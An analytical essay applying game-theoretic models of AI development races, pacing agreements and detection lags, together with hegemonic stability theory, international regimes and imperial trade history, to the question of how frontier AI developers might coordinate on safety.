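"Pacing only" is less reassuring than it sounds, because at a hazard of 1.2 the table describes an assurance game, in which racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. Fudenberg and Koh can exclude racing because they require a strategy to make sense in every situation, including one where a firm is slightly ahead. The leader controls the frontier, so it can reduce the danger by slowing down. When two firms are exactly level, neither has this control, since the frontier advances if either races.

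### How quickly cheating has to show

Everything so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a model and deploying it. The rival learns of the model only at deployment, when the model also starts to earn profit and create risk. Assuming that risk starts only then is generous to the developers, because a model can also do damage inside a laboratory.

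A firm that starts racing in secret has L units of time before its rival can respond. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. Let B(L) be the value of cheating. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, profits before detection shrink in present value at the rate 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. After detection the rate is 3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9, but the lead multiplies the cheat's profits by e^(0.5L). Adding the two periods gives

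B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(0.5L) × e^(−2.9L)/2.9

which simplifies to

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L).

If the rival detects cheating immediately, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as joint racing. If the rival never detects it, cheating is worth 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it lasts only if the detection lag L is short enough to keep the value of cheating, B(L), from exceeding 0.400. Setting B(L) = 0.400 gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so the longest such lag is about 0.61 time units.

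The longest lag that pacing can survive is shorter when the technology is less dangerous, because fear of disaster then deters cheating less and inspection has to deter it more. The limit is 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.6. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing can survive any lag.

Converting these limits into calendar time depends on the firms' discount rate. If they discounted profits at 30% a year, r = 3 would make one time unit ten years long, and 0.61 would be about six years. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate the lag among real developers, but they suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or eliminate it by tracking internal research.

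Faster detection isn't always an improvement, however. *Racing to Ruin*, a July paper by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can't restart, and that its rival learns it has stopped after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may do either.

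Quicker news that a firm has stopped makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it less risky to keep going and wait for proof that the rival has stopped. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, both can still stop at the outset. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. So a modest improvement in inspection could break an agreement that held under poor inspection. This result depends on stopping being permanent and on firms being deeply suspicious of each other, but many developers do regard at least one competitor as reckless.

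### What an authority would have to do

**At a low hazard, an authority would have to compel firms to pace.** In the example with a hazard of 0.4, suppose each firm chose one speed permanently. To make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did, an authority would need a guaranteed penalty of slightly more than 0.126, about a quarter of what a lone racer expects to earn. Each firm would then get 0.400 instead of the 0.417 it would get if both raced, so both would have good reason to lobby against the authority. The only argument for compulsion here is that a disaster would also harm people outside the firms.

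**When the hazard is moderate, a central authority could do much less.** It could announce a starting date for pacing, confirm that both firms had begun, and make sure that each soon learned of any cheating. Each firm's readiness to resume racing would deter the other from cheating. An inspectorate with good access and a reputation for honesty could do this without fining anyone.

The inspectorate would have to act early, though. Suppose both firms are already above the threshold and would have to pause for w time units while safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, pausing and then pacing is worth 0.256 + 0.144 × e^(−3.9w), while racing on is worth 0.345. Once w is more than about 0.12, the firms prefer to race. Even a perfectly informed inspectorate would be too late, and the firms would have to be forced to slow down.

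The agreement the firms prefer may not be the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the firms are patient enough relative to the profits from progress, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns racing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. An authority that helped them coordinate would have to care which agreement they reached.

**At a high hazard it might have nothing to do,** apart from reassuring firms that would otherwise expect each other to race.

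An authority could also change which of these cases applies. If public money for safety research raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. A hazard of 0.9 would then rule out universal racing, and a hazard of 0.4 would be just high enough to make pacing possible. Paying for research doesn't require power over anyone's training runs. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard starts at zero and climbs gradually above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to the firms' top speed.

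### More than two firms

Many of these models have only two players. That assumption is awkward when the field includes Google, SpaceXAI and the Chinese laboratories, though it might be reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a two-player race, which it applies to the United States and China, but it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too.

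The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number. Each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them own, while arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept it. The answer is

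**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

where r is now the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three laboratories the total is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would accept the delay for only 0.25%.

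| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Takeoff here is the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three laboratories would choose 50%. He also assumed that adding a laboratory doesn't by itself add danger. If each laboratory does add its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

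Restraint by one laboratory achieves fairly little. In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories drops to 0.06%, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But his laboratories each choose one share and keep it, so they can't respond if another cheats. His model therefore leaves out the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a limit he acknowledges. His result is a good argument against restraint by one company, but a weaker one against a pact whose members watch each other.

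It is unclear how well that threat works in a larger group. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their limits on how far a race goes holds for any number of firms, provided everyone sees immediately when someone stops. Each firm that stops knows the rest will notice and follow. If information is slow or patchy, this sequence could fail at any firm. Restarting the race to punish one cheat also punishes every member that kept its word, so members may hesitate to do it.

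Gan's results also suggest that safety requirements are a poor substitute for a limit on speed. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the three racing laboratories would put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. He therefore expects the White House accord not to slow the race, though its audits could still reduce risk.

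He finds one way to reach the coordinated pace without a central authority. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added to the shared frontier. In practice, laboratories would delay publication or keep their best results private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they released. Someone might still have to force laboratories to publish, even if no one had to force them to slow down.

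### Whose losses count, and who knows the hazard

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of those losses into account. Real executives have families and reputations, and liability law could make their companies pay for some of the harm, so voluntary restraint is more likely than in the model. But it may not be enough, because two companies that count a little of the social loss may still prefer a pace that is far too fast for everyone else.

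Models of rival countries differ on the same question. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats their race as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone cuts safety to the minimum. Each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, which closely resembles αA − βB. That measure of security has no term for a disaster that hits both, which helps explain why both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a different two-player model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about whether governments see catastrophe as a loss of their own, which can't be settled mathematically.

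A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the hazard. In the example, the difference between a hazard of 0.4 and one of 0.6 determines whether pacing is possible. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 and its rival believes it is 0.6, they will disagree about whether a pact is worth having, even if both are honest and can see everything the other does. Similarly, when Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the benefit of a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

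The speed of safety progress is uncertain too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that pacing proposals offer both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay, but both depend on how productive safety research turns out to be. In its example, the final model's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. A central authority wouldn't know how fast safety research will progress either. It could commission a shared risk assessment, which might narrow the disagreement between firms, but if the assessment was wrong, the authority would impose the mistake on all of them at once.

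### Agreeing on the terms

Fudenberg and Koh's firms have the same profit formula and face one obvious safe rule, to move at speed g. Real developers would have to choose among many possible limits, and a cap on computing power that suits the leader may ruin a follower. The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly all attempts at cooperation between states begin with a problem of this kind. All the parties would prefer any of several deals to no deal, but they rank those deals differently. They face the temptation to cheat only after they have settled on one. He thought scholars often posed a false choice when they asked whether a case was a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, because most cases involve both, one after the other.

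The standard view was that cooperation is easier when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. If they care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation deters them from cheating. Two states can leave each other's spy satellites alone, for instance, because each could shoot down the other's. Fearon accepted this but argued that the terms of an agreement matter more if it is going to last. Each side then has a reason to hold out for better terms, which can delay a deal. He thought this explained the early Cold War arms competition better than the standard view did.

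The same tension applies to pacing. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, greater patience makes Fudenberg and Koh's firms more willing to pace. It would also make real firms more willing to spend another six months arguing over whose training runs count. Durable institutions make cheating easier to detect and punish, but they also raise the value of getting the rules right at the start. An authority that could impose terms would avoid most of this delay, even where the firms could enforce a finished agreement themselves.

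Delay is especially harmful if the chance to agree is temporary. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that restrain themselves only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As that time shrinks, they need more monitoring, until its cost exceeds what one of them gains from cooperating. In the paper's main example, voluntary cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9. Two countries that spent the first year negotiating would have about seven months left in which to cooperate.

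## When a dominant actor pays for order, and when a small group can

Nobody has to spend a year negotiating an arrangement if one actor is willing to bear the whole burden of it. Hegemonic stability theory holds that order among independent states usually depends on such an actor. The theory grew out of an attempt to explain the Great Depression.

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the slump on a lack of leadership, as Cohen recounts in *A Really Big Question* (2008). Kindleberger thought that a stable world economy needed some country to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad when business was bad, and supply emergency money in a crisis. Britain had led in the late nineteenth century but could no longer afford to, and the United States wasn't yet willing, though it had the money. He concluded that the world economy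 needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". He had also seen leadership work, having helped in 1947 to draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe.

Kindleberger regarded stability as a public good. He expected the leader to carry more than its share of the burden and saw this as part of leading.

### Who buys a good that everyone enjoys

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a selfish leader might pay for order. Suppose a public good costs 30 and brings a group benefits worth 100. A member who receives 40% of the benefit will buy the good alone, because it still gains 10 after paying the full cost. The other members receive the remaining 60 without paying anything. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would come out ahead even after bearing the entire cost.

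If the group instead has five equal members, each receives 20. None will pay the cost of 30 alone, but any two can split it and gain 5 each.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Net gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with 40% of the benefit | The leader | Leader 10, others 60 between them | 70 |
| Five equals who can't agree | Nobody | None | 0 |
| Five equals, two of whom agree | Two pay 15 each | 5 each for the payers, 20 each for the rest | 70 |
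| Five equals who all share | Each pays 6 | 14 each | 70 |

Whether a member pays for the good depends on how its share of the benefit compares with the cost. A rich actor that gains little from the good won't buy it.

Once two of the equals have agreed, neither has a reason to stop paying, because the other wouldn't continue alone. But any two of the five could pay, which makes ten possible pairs, and everyone would rather be one of the three who pay nothing. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, reach a similar conclusion about states. Several leaders can supply a public good together without a binding agreement, but more than one combination of payers is stable, and each state prefers a different one.

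Splitting the cost five ways looks fairer than having a leader pay it all, but it is harder to sustain. If one member quits, the other four can pay 7.5 each and still gain 12.5. The quitter can expect them to do so, raising its own gain from 14 to 20. The same temptation exists with four payers and with three, so the group may shrink to two unless the others can credibly threaten to stop paying. A leader that pays alone avoids the argument over who pays, which saves the group 70 for each period the argument would have lasted.

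### Leaders who give and leaders who collect

The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner doubted that a great power would be as generous as Kindleberger's leader. Gilpin argued that an economic order serves the interests of its strongest members and lasts only until challengers catch up. In a 1976 study of trade, Krasner assumed that states pursue national goals and predicted that trade would be most open while a hegemon was rising. In both accounts, the hegemon opens its markets because it benefits, and it may threaten other states to make them open theirs.

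*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates these benevolent and coercive strands because they have different implications for who gains. Suppose the leader in the example can charge the others everything they gain from the good. It then receives 40 from the good and 60 from the others, pays 30, and nets 70, while the others net nothing. The group's total gain is 70 whether the leader is generous or takes everything, so the total alone doesn't show who gains.

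Coercion does have an advantage. A leader with only 20% of the benefit wouldn't buy the good alone, but it would if it could collect a little over 10 from the others. The same power could let it charge them more than the good is worth to them. (Olson later argued that a ruler who expects to stay has reason to take less than everything.)

Snidal's main objection applies to both strands, which depend on two assumptions: that the issue at stake is a public good, and that the other states can't organise without a hegemon. He thought the second was likely to fail. If it does, a hegemon's decline can leave the group better off overall and distribute the gains better. Suppose the coercive leader loses its power to collect, its share falls to 20%, and two members agree to pay. Before, the leader gained 70 and the others gained nothing. Now the two who pay gain 5 each and the other three gain 20 each.

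The total gain can also rise when the leader's share shrinks. Suppose an upgrade costs another 30 and adds benefits of 60. A leader with 40% of the benefits would gain only 24 from the upgrade, so it wouldn't buy it, and the others may be used to leaving everything to the leader. Once the leader is too small to buy even the basic version, they have to organise or go without. If all five organise, they would do best to buy both the basic version and the upgrade, which raises the total gain from 70 to 100.

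Thomas Schelling called a core that can do this a k-group. It is small enough for each member to contribute on condition that the others do. Olson's intermediate group is similar, in that nobody would contribute alone but everyone would notice if a member stopped. In the example, k is two.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought the critics had overstated their case, because their small groups face the same difficulties that the theory tried to describe. Each state's best choice depends on what the others do, and none knows enough about the others. Someone also has to punish members who don't contribute. Hausken and Plümper credit Gowa with the point that costly enforcement is itself a public good, so a small group has to get its members to contribute to enforcement before it can punish anyone.

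Gowa also answered the political scientist John Conybeare, who argued that a hegemon has the strongest incentive to exploit weaker countries. A large importer can use tariffs to push down the prices it pays, so a selfish hegemon might not want free trade. She replied that concern for its reputation could restrain it. She cites estimates that free trade cost Britain at most 4% of its national income, or about 0.5% in the very short run, and that Britain gained overall if its example led other countries to cut their tariffs. If the lower estimates are right, Britain needed very little generosity to lead.

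Gowa's reply is convincing about how hard it is for a small group to hold together, but it doesn't show that only a hegemon can succeed. She thought the theory's more serious flaw was that it neglected the politics of trade between states with no government above them.

### What institutions save, and why they can last

The political scientist Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980, though he didn't accept it. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) argued that it explains only the supply of order. He asked why governments would want standing rules when they could make a separate deal whenever they needed one. He called a set of shared principles, norms, rules and procedures a regime, and used the postwar trade system as an example.

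Keohane started from Coase's later argument that independent parties can bargain to an efficient result if legal liability is clear, information is perfect and bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds between governments. Keohane concluded that a regime is useful if it improves any of them. He thought regimes do little to create binding liability and much more to improve information and lower bargaining costs.

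Whether a regime is worth building depends partly on how many deals it will be used for. If a separate deal costs a to negotiate, a deal inside the regime costs b, and the regime costs F to set up, it pays for itself once the number of deals exceeds

**F / (a − b)**

With a = 5, b = 2 and F = 24, the members need more than eight deals for a regime to be worthwhile. Keohane therefore expected demand for regimes to be higher where many issues affect each other, though he noted that these links can also make a regime harder to set up.

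The formula also helps explain how a regime can outlast the hegemon that built it. After the members have spent the 24 to build it, only upkeep matters. If upkeep is 6 a year, the regime is worth keeping as long as it handles more than two deals a year. A group that could never have built the regime might still be able to maintain it. Keohane developed this argument in *After Hegemony* (1984).

Better information matters because governments, like companies, may refuse a good deal when they can't tell what they are getting. One side may know more than the other, an agreement may encourage carelessness, or a partner may promise what it can't deliver. Keohane also noticed that the most eager members may be the least useful. If states agree to share research, weak states have much to gain and little to give, so the scheme fails unless strong states join. A pact among AI developers to share safety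 research could have the same problem.

Keohane's regimes are not central authorities, because they have no coercive power of their own. Any punishment has to come from their members. He also pointed out that some regimes, such as alliances and cartels, exist to harm outsiders, and that this harm can exceed the members' gains.

### The evidence from tariffs and trade

Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 were both dominant while trade was relatively open, and between the world wars there was neither a willing leader nor much openness. But two hegemons are very few cases from which to draw a general law. Closer tests were discouraging:

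- Krasner compared trade openness with the distribution of power in six periods from 1820 to the 1970s. By his own account, his theory explained half of them.
- The economist Barry Eichengreen studied how monetary systems began, operated and broke down under the gold standard, between the wars, and under the postwar Bretton Woods system. According to Cohen, he found evidence for and against the theory, and hegemony seemed neither necessary nor sufficient.
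- Several scholars tested the theory on trade. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, call the results mixed. They add that British power peaked as two-sided trade deals were spreading, and that the newly dominant United States also preferred such deals in the 1930s.

More recent work gives the theory more support. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025, written for the 2026 American Economic Association meeting) cites a study covering 180 years, which found that trade agreements were more numerous and more effective when there was a hegemon. This is a correlation, and it concerns agreements, whereas Krasner was trying to explain openness.

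Tariffs since the Second World War seem to support Keohane's view. Industrial countries cut their average tariff on manufactured goods from about 40% in 1948 to under 5% in 2024, while the American share of world output fell from more than 45% to about 26%. Trade became freer as American dominance declined, as one would expect if the rules no longer depended on it.

But Cohen thinks that scholars greatly exaggerated America's decline. Much of it was other countries recovering from the war, and it had mostly levelled off by the end of the 1980s. If America was still the hegemon, the survival of open trade doesn't show that institutions can sustain it without one. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, suggests instead that a group of great powers took over the hegemon's role in the mid-1970s. These explanations are hard to tell apart using trade history.

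A stronger test may be happening now. Carvalho and colleagues report that from 2008 to 2023 governments introduced far more measures protecting their own industries than opening trade. The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has had too few to hear a case since 2019. An institution may outlive its founder's dominance and still be unable to function if the founder turns against it.

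### Which leaders build institutions

Stone and colleagues' model helps explain why a leader would pay for an institution. The leader chooses a coalition and demands the same effort from every member. If a member shirks, everyone stops contributing for several rounds. States outside the coalition benefit from the public good without contributing.

This works only if members believe that the leader would really stop, and the more a leader gains from the good, the harder that is to believe. In the earlier example, suppose all five members split the cost of 30 in proportion to their benefits, and each values the next round at 95% of the present one. If one of the smaller members quits, the leader can continue without that member, or stop for a while and then resume with everyone.

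| Leader's share of the benefit | Gain per round with everyone | Gain per round without the quitter | Longest stoppage worth threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (all equal) | 14 | 12.5 | Two rounds |
| 40% | 28 | 25.9 | One round |
| 60% | 42 | 40 | None |

A leader with 60% loses so little when a small member quits that it would rather carry on, and the small members know this.

In the model, a leader demands more effort from fewer partners as it grows, which contradicts the idea that a stronger hegemon brings wider cooperation. Stone and colleagues simulated worlds with many small states and increased the leader's size from about a third to half of the others' combined size. The effort it demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while its coalition shrank from 44% to 32% of that total.

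In Stone and colleagues' model, an institution lets states react every round instead of every other round, which shortens the time a cheat can go unpunished. Fudenberg and Koh's detection lag plays the same role between two AI companies. Only leaders above a certain size find an institution worthwhile, because they have the most trouble keeping small members in line. But if it is easy to shut out states that don't contribute, the largest leaders do that instead. One might have expected the United States to choose exclusion after 1945. Stone and colleagues explain that it didn't because it needed its allies against the Soviet Union. That is plausible, but they fitted the explanation to a case whose outcome they already knew.

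### When a leader keeps rules that bind it

Carvalho and colleagues model when the leading country will accept rules instead of bargaining by strength. The leader chooses between the two systems each period, and another country can take the lead. Setting up rules costs the leader c, while abandoning them costs nothing.

They distinguish a hegemon from a merely dominant country. A hegemon is so strong that smaller countries won't risk dealing with it unless rules protect them, so it gains by accepting rules that limit its own power. A dominant country is strong enough to drive hard bargains but not strong enough to scare everyone off, so in the short run it prefers to have no rules.

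As a result, only a hegemon creates rules, which supports Kindleberger. But a dominant country may keep rules it has inherited because it might later be the weaker party, which supports Keohane. This happens only under fairly strict conditions: countries must care about the future, the lead must change hands often enough, and c must be moderate. If rules take too many resources to build, nobody builds them. If they take very few, a dominant country can drop them today, knowing that the next hegemon will restore them.

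The paper's numerical example shows how much turnover matters. Under rules, both of its countries get 1 per period. Without rules, a dominant country gets 1.1 and the other 0.8, while under a hegemon both get nothing. A dominant country has a 10% chance of staying dominant next period, a 45% chance of becoming a hegemon, and a 45% chance of losing the lead. If countries value the next period at 90% of the present one, these numbers imply that the dominant country keeps the rules whenever c is at least 0.03. Now raise its chance of staying dominant to 90% and cut the other two to 5% each. It would keep the rules only if c were at least 1.17, and at that price not even a hegemon would build them. (Both thresholds are arithmetic from the paper's payoffs, not results it reports.)

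When two leaders are equally strong, each can gain by exploiting its market power while the other holds back. If both have to support the rules, they must coordinate, and if one can support them alone, each would like the other to do it. Carvalho and colleagues find that rules are easier to sustain among several smaller leaders, who have less market power to exploit.

### Who could pay for AI's public goods

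The AI goods that a leader might supply differ in whether one payer is enough:

| Good | Can the provider shut others out? | Is one payer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Yes, by keeping the tests private | To design them, yes; each developer still has to let evaluators in |
| Incident reporting | Not once a report is public | To run the register, yes; each developer still has to report |
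| Security standards | From the text, hardly; from warnings about specific weaknesses, yes | To write them, yes; each developer still has to apply them |
| Pacing | No | No |

Designing tests, running a register and writing standards cost very little compared with training a frontier model, so a government or any large developer could afford them. But a developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the good in the example is a shared set of tests, and half of its benefit of 100 goes to the public. A developer with 40% of the industry's half gains 20, which is less than the cost of 30, so it won't pay alone. With five equal developers, each gains 10, so four must share the cost to make it worthwhile, compared with two if the industry received the full benefit. A government that counted the public's 50 as its own gain would pay for the tests by itself.

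The United States government could therefore make this a privileged group, in Olson's sense, without power over anyone's training runs. Money won't produce honest incident reports, though. After an event like July's attack on Hugging Face, every developer can learn from a full account, but the company that writes it bears the embarrassment and legal risk. A government could offer some legal protection in return for reports or make reporting compulsory.

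Shutting out those who don't contribute would be an easy way to enforce contributions to some of these goods. A group of developers could share warnings about weaknesses only with companies that send in their own. But if thieves steal a dangerous model from a company outside the group, the members suffer too. Excluding free riders may therefore hurt the members more than tolerating them would, as with America's allies after 1945.

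Pacing doesn't fit Olson's example because, as Gan's model showed, one actor can't slow everyone down by holding back alone. A leader could pay the others to slow down or force them to. The American government might do either with companies at home, but it has much weaker means of influencing Chinese ones, such as restrictions on chips.

Since OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer, the frontier developers behave somewhat like a k-group on evaluator access. They are few enough to notice if one of them withdraws. By the end of September, they had not formed a k-group for pacing. Such a group would have to include every company close enough to take the lead. Antitrust law is a particular obstacle to k-groups because the members' promises have to depend on each other.

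In Carvalho and colleagues' model of tariffs, two strong leaders find it hardest to keep rules. Anthropic and OpenAI loosely resemble those leaders if they dominate the frontier, as Alberto believes. But the lead in AI changes hands quickly, and a company that expects to be behind next year has a reason to want rules that protect whoever is behind. It has less reason if it believes the next lead will be permanent.

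## What a common ruler saves on security, and what empires show

A hegemon can write the rules of trade while every other country keeps its own army. A common ruler can also disarm the countries under it and settle their disputes. How much that saves depends on why those countries were arming.

Jervis's states arm because none can be sure that the others mean it no harm. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, describes a cost that would remain even if each state knew what the other wanted. In his model, two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks, help to seize territory, and give a state more say in disputes that never lead to war. Both states could save money by agreeing to arm less, but only up to a point, because a state that disarms too far gives the other a reason to attack. Fearon calls this limit the war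 constraint.

### Why arming makes peace worth less

The war constraint becomes harder to satisfy as states arm. Suppose two states each have an income of 100 a year. If they fight, the winner gets 180 a year and no longer needs to arm, while the loser gets nothing. (These figures are invented, and the example is much simpler than Fearon's model.) If each state spends 5 a year on arms, peace is worth 95 to it, so it will attack only if its chance of winning is above 95/180, or about 53%. If each spends 12, peace is worth 88, and a chance above about 49% is enough. Two states with even odds and unchanged aims would therefore keep the peace when arms cost each of them 5 a year, but fight when arms cost 12.

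This creates a feedback loop. When one state buys arms to deter the other, the other buys more in reply, and the cost makes peace less attractive to both. Each must then lower the other's chance of winning a little further to deter it, which takes still more arms.

With a pact, states can safely give up the arms they buy to do better in disputes, but not the arms they need to deter an attack. A ruler who could stop any attack might reduce arms below the level needed for deterrence, and only this further saving counts in favour of having a ruler.

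### How many arms a stable peace takes

The level of arms depends largely on how easy it is to attack. The draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) calculates this level for two identical states whose weapons accumulate. In each period, a state can build one unit, see whether the other has built one, and then decide whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender.

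If the states are patient and value conquest enough, they keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. With a units each, this requires

**a + 1 < m × a**

so each state stops at the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1). When an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, one unit each is enough. When a 10% advantage is enough to win, each state builds 11.

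Fearon doesn't include a ruler, but his formula allows a rough comparison. Suppose a ruler disarms both states and wants enough units to defeat them together even if each has secretly built one. The ruler then needs at least 2m units.

| Advantage an attacker needs (m) | Units each rival builds | Both rivals together | Units a ruler needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
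| 1.25 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 22 | 3 |

When defence is easy, a common ruler needs more arms than the two rival states would have bought, because the ruler must attack to put down a rebellion. The ruler saves most of the rivals' arms spending when a small advantage is decisive. This comparison excludes the cost of conquering the two states.

Inspection can provide part of the same saving. In Fearon's model, a strong defence has the same effect as a small limit on what a state can build before the other notices. If m is 1.5 and a state could build two units unnoticed instead of one, each state would need five units to be safe instead of three. Inspectors who caught the build-up after one unit would save four of the ten units, and neither state would have to give up the right to refuse.

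In a fuller version of the model, the chance of winning rises gradually with a state's advantage. The stable level of arms is higher if states want territory more, if war harms them less, if attack is easier, or if they are worse at spotting a sudden build-up. If that level is too expensive to reach, they fight at the start. When a state that wants only safety faces one that wants territory, Fearon finds that the peaceful state arms more on average, because the greedy one has no use for a large army unless it can gain something with it.

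The parallel with AI developers is loose, because one company can't conquer another. But if a secret training run could give its owner a lead that no rival could overcome, m would be close to 1. Developers might then keep racing to protect themselves even if they all knew each other's aims. Quick detection would help, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but reassurance about a rival's intentions would help much less than in the assurance game.

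### Protection in return for obedience

States don't have to be annexed to spend less on defence. The political scientist David Lake, in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), studied countries that accept some American authority and receive American protection in return. He measured subordination in two ways:

- **Security:** how many American troops a country hosts relative to its population, and how few alliances it has with countries outside the American network.
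- **Economic:** how far a country ties its currency to the dollar, and how much it depends on trade with the United States.

He found that more subordinate countries spend a smaller share of national income on defence and are more open to trade. One would expect this if the United States provides some of their defence.

The causes could also run the other way. A government that dislikes military spending has a reason to look for a protector, which would make protection seem to save more than it does. A government in great danger may both host American troops and spend heavily, which would make protection seem to save less than it does. Japan and South Korea both host large American forces, but for decades Japan spent only about 1% of its national income on defence, while South Korea, with a hostile neighbour across its border, spent more than twice that share. Japan's low spending has several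 possible causes, including a constitution that American occupiers drafted.

Small allies may also spend little on defence because, like the small members of Olson's groups, they free-ride on American protection. Such an ally might refuse most American requests and still have a defence budget much like an obedient country's.

Low budgets among protected countries also don't show that the whole group saves. Suppose five countries each spend 4 on defence, or 20 in total. One becomes the protector and raises its spending to 10, and the other four cut theirs to 2. Those four have halved their budgets, but the group still spends 18, a saving of only 10%. If the protector had to spend 13, the group would spend 21, more than before, but a study of only the other four would still find that their spending had halved.

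### Trade under imperial rule

Empires went further than American protection, because colonies generally had no right to refuse. To study how empires affected trade, Mitchener and Weidenmier collected more than 21,000 observations on 880 pairs of countries and colonies between 1870 and 1913, mostly from British government statistics, for *Trade and Empire* (2008). They used a gravity model, which predicts more trade between places that are large and close together. Reliable income figures were scarce for colonies, so they measured size by population and added railway mileage. They tested whether two places in the same empire traded more than the model would otherwise predict.

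They concluded that an empire roughly doubled trade between its members, but their estimates range from an increase of 54% to one of 486%. The highest estimate compares different pairs of places, allowing for how much each place trades in general. The lowest compares trade between the same two places before and after they joined or left a common empire. This lowest estimate is more convincing because it removes the effect of anything permanent about the pair, such as an old trading relationship. But it relies on places whose status changed during the period, many of them new African colonies, so it is weaker evidence about long-held colonies such as Australia.

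Empires may also have seized places that were already promising trading partners. To account for this, Mitchener and Weidenmier used the area that rival empires had held five years earlier to predict which places would belong to an empire, reasoning that governments took colonies partly because they feared their rivals' expansion. The estimated effect hardly changed. The estimate would still be biased if rivals' conquests affected a colony's trade directly, for example by closing other markets to it.

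Mitchener and Weidenmier next tried to explain the effect by replacing the single measure of empire with several policies that empires used. The table shows their estimates converted into percentage increases in trade, with the gold standard and the voluntary Latin and Scandinavian currency unions for comparison.

| Arrangement | Comparing different pairs | Following the same pair over time |
|---|---|---|
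| Imperial currency union | 338% to 371% | 17% to 29% |
| Voluntary currency union | 92% to 93% | 5% to 24% |
| Gold standard | −1% to 21% | 20% to 47% |
| Common language | 21% to 29% | No estimate, since language didn't change |
| Preferential tariffs | 134% to 168% | 26% to 37% |
| Customs union | 44% to 131% | 20% to 39% |

A common currency and a common language reduce transaction costs, because merchants don't have to change money or hire interpreters and can read each other's contracts. Tariff preferences instead tax goods from outside the empire more heavily than goods from inside it. A customs union saves its members money by removing most tariffs between them, but it usually keeps a common tariff on goods from outside.

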